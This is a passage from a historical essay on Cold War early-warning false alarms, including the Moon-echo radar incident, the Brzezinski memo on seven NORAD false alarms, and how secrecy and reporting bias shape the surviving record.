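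Physics makes the explanation plausible. A radar measures distance by timing an echo, and it can mistake a late echo from one pulse for an early echo from the next. Suppose it sends 30 pulses a second. Radio waves travel 300,000 kilometres a second, so an echo from up to 5,000 kilometres away returns before the next pulse leaves. The Moon is about 384,000 kilometres away, and its echo arrives more than 70 pulses late:

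apparent distance = 384,000 − (76 × 5,000) = 4,000 km

A computer programmed to treat every echo as a return from the latest pulse would calculate that an object was 4,000 kilometres away, within range of a missile-warning radar. This distance is based on an illustrative pulse rate.

Popular versions of the story commonly add details that the Archive's summary does not contain.

| Detail | Support |
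|---|---|
| The radar received echoes from the Moon and reported an attack | The 1975 history, as the Archive summarises it |
| People soon recognised the error | The same history, and a White House memo from 1978 |
| The computer was 99.9 per cent certain | Later retellings |
| An officer doubted the attack because the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, was in New York | Later retellings. Khrushchev was at the United Nations that autumn, but this does not show that anyone at NORAD relied on it |
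| The alarm nearly started a world war | The title of Today I Found Out's article, among others |

The middle two may be true, and a NORAD log or an account that one of the officers gave soon afterwards would be enough to support them. Khrushchev's visit also shows how a true detail can make an unproven conversation more believable, because a reader who confirms that he was in New York may feel that the whole anecdote has been confirmed.

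After Carter visited the Pentagon's command centre, Brzezinski (1978) told him in a memo, *Questions From Your NMCC Visit*, that there had been seven false alarms since the radar network began operating in 1960. In every case, the commander of NORAD had assessed his confidence in the warning as "no". The memo does not name Thule, but the radar there belonged to that network, so the Moon alarm should be one of the seven. This counts against any version in which NORAD itself was nearly certain of an attack. It doesn't refute the figure of 99.9 per cent, because a computer could have given a very high rating before the commander rejected it.

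### Which cases leave a record

Historians know more about American false alerts than Soviet ones largely because they can read more American files, so the known cases cannot establish which country had more. Soviet papers are so scarce that a single witness, such as Petrov, can determine how people understand an incident. For the American alerts, researchers can compare Odom's worries with Brown's assurances.

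American files have large gaps too. The Black Vault, a website that publishes documents obtained through freedom-of-information requests, asked several agencies for records of the alert of 3 June 1980. Most replied that they had none. The National Archives eventually released 38 pages in two batches, the first after nearly two years. Unredacted (2012), the National Security Archive's blog, criticised officials for withholding pages on the false alerts even though Gates had already published the story of Brzezinski's call. One of the four recommendations in Odom's list from June 1980 is still completely blank.

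Secrecy also delays the study of what Soviet leaders believed. A top-secret American report of 1990 concluded that the United States might have put relations with Moscow "on a hair trigger" in 1983. The National Security Archive obtained the report only after a 12-year fight, according to The World's *Declassified document casts a new light on Soviet war scare in 1983* (2015). The report is evidence of how American analysts came to see the danger, but only Soviet papers could show directly what Soviet leaders thought.

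The outcome of an incident affects its record even more. The destruction of flight 655 led to a formal investigation. By contrast, when a computer mistake set off a seven-minute conference call in June 1978, Odom (1978) covered it in *Daily Report Item*, a short note that Brzezinski had asked for.

The same gap affects air defence, where crews who rightly hold fire rarely prompt an inquiry. Suppose every mistaken shootdown becomes public, but only one correct refusal to fire in fifty does. A historian who finds four shootdowns and two refusals should then estimate that there were four shootdowns and about a hundred refusals. Nobody can make this correction in practice, because the real rate of reporting is unknown.

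In early warning, the bias may be in the opposite direction. Every known false alert ended without a nuclear launch, and officials tend to record only the final verdict. Brzezinski's memo lists all seven alarms as "no", whether the commander decided at once or after several minutes of doubt. A count of correct verdicts can therefore hide how close some of them were. Odom's memo of October 1979 records those minutes of doubt because he was on the line and wrote it the same day.
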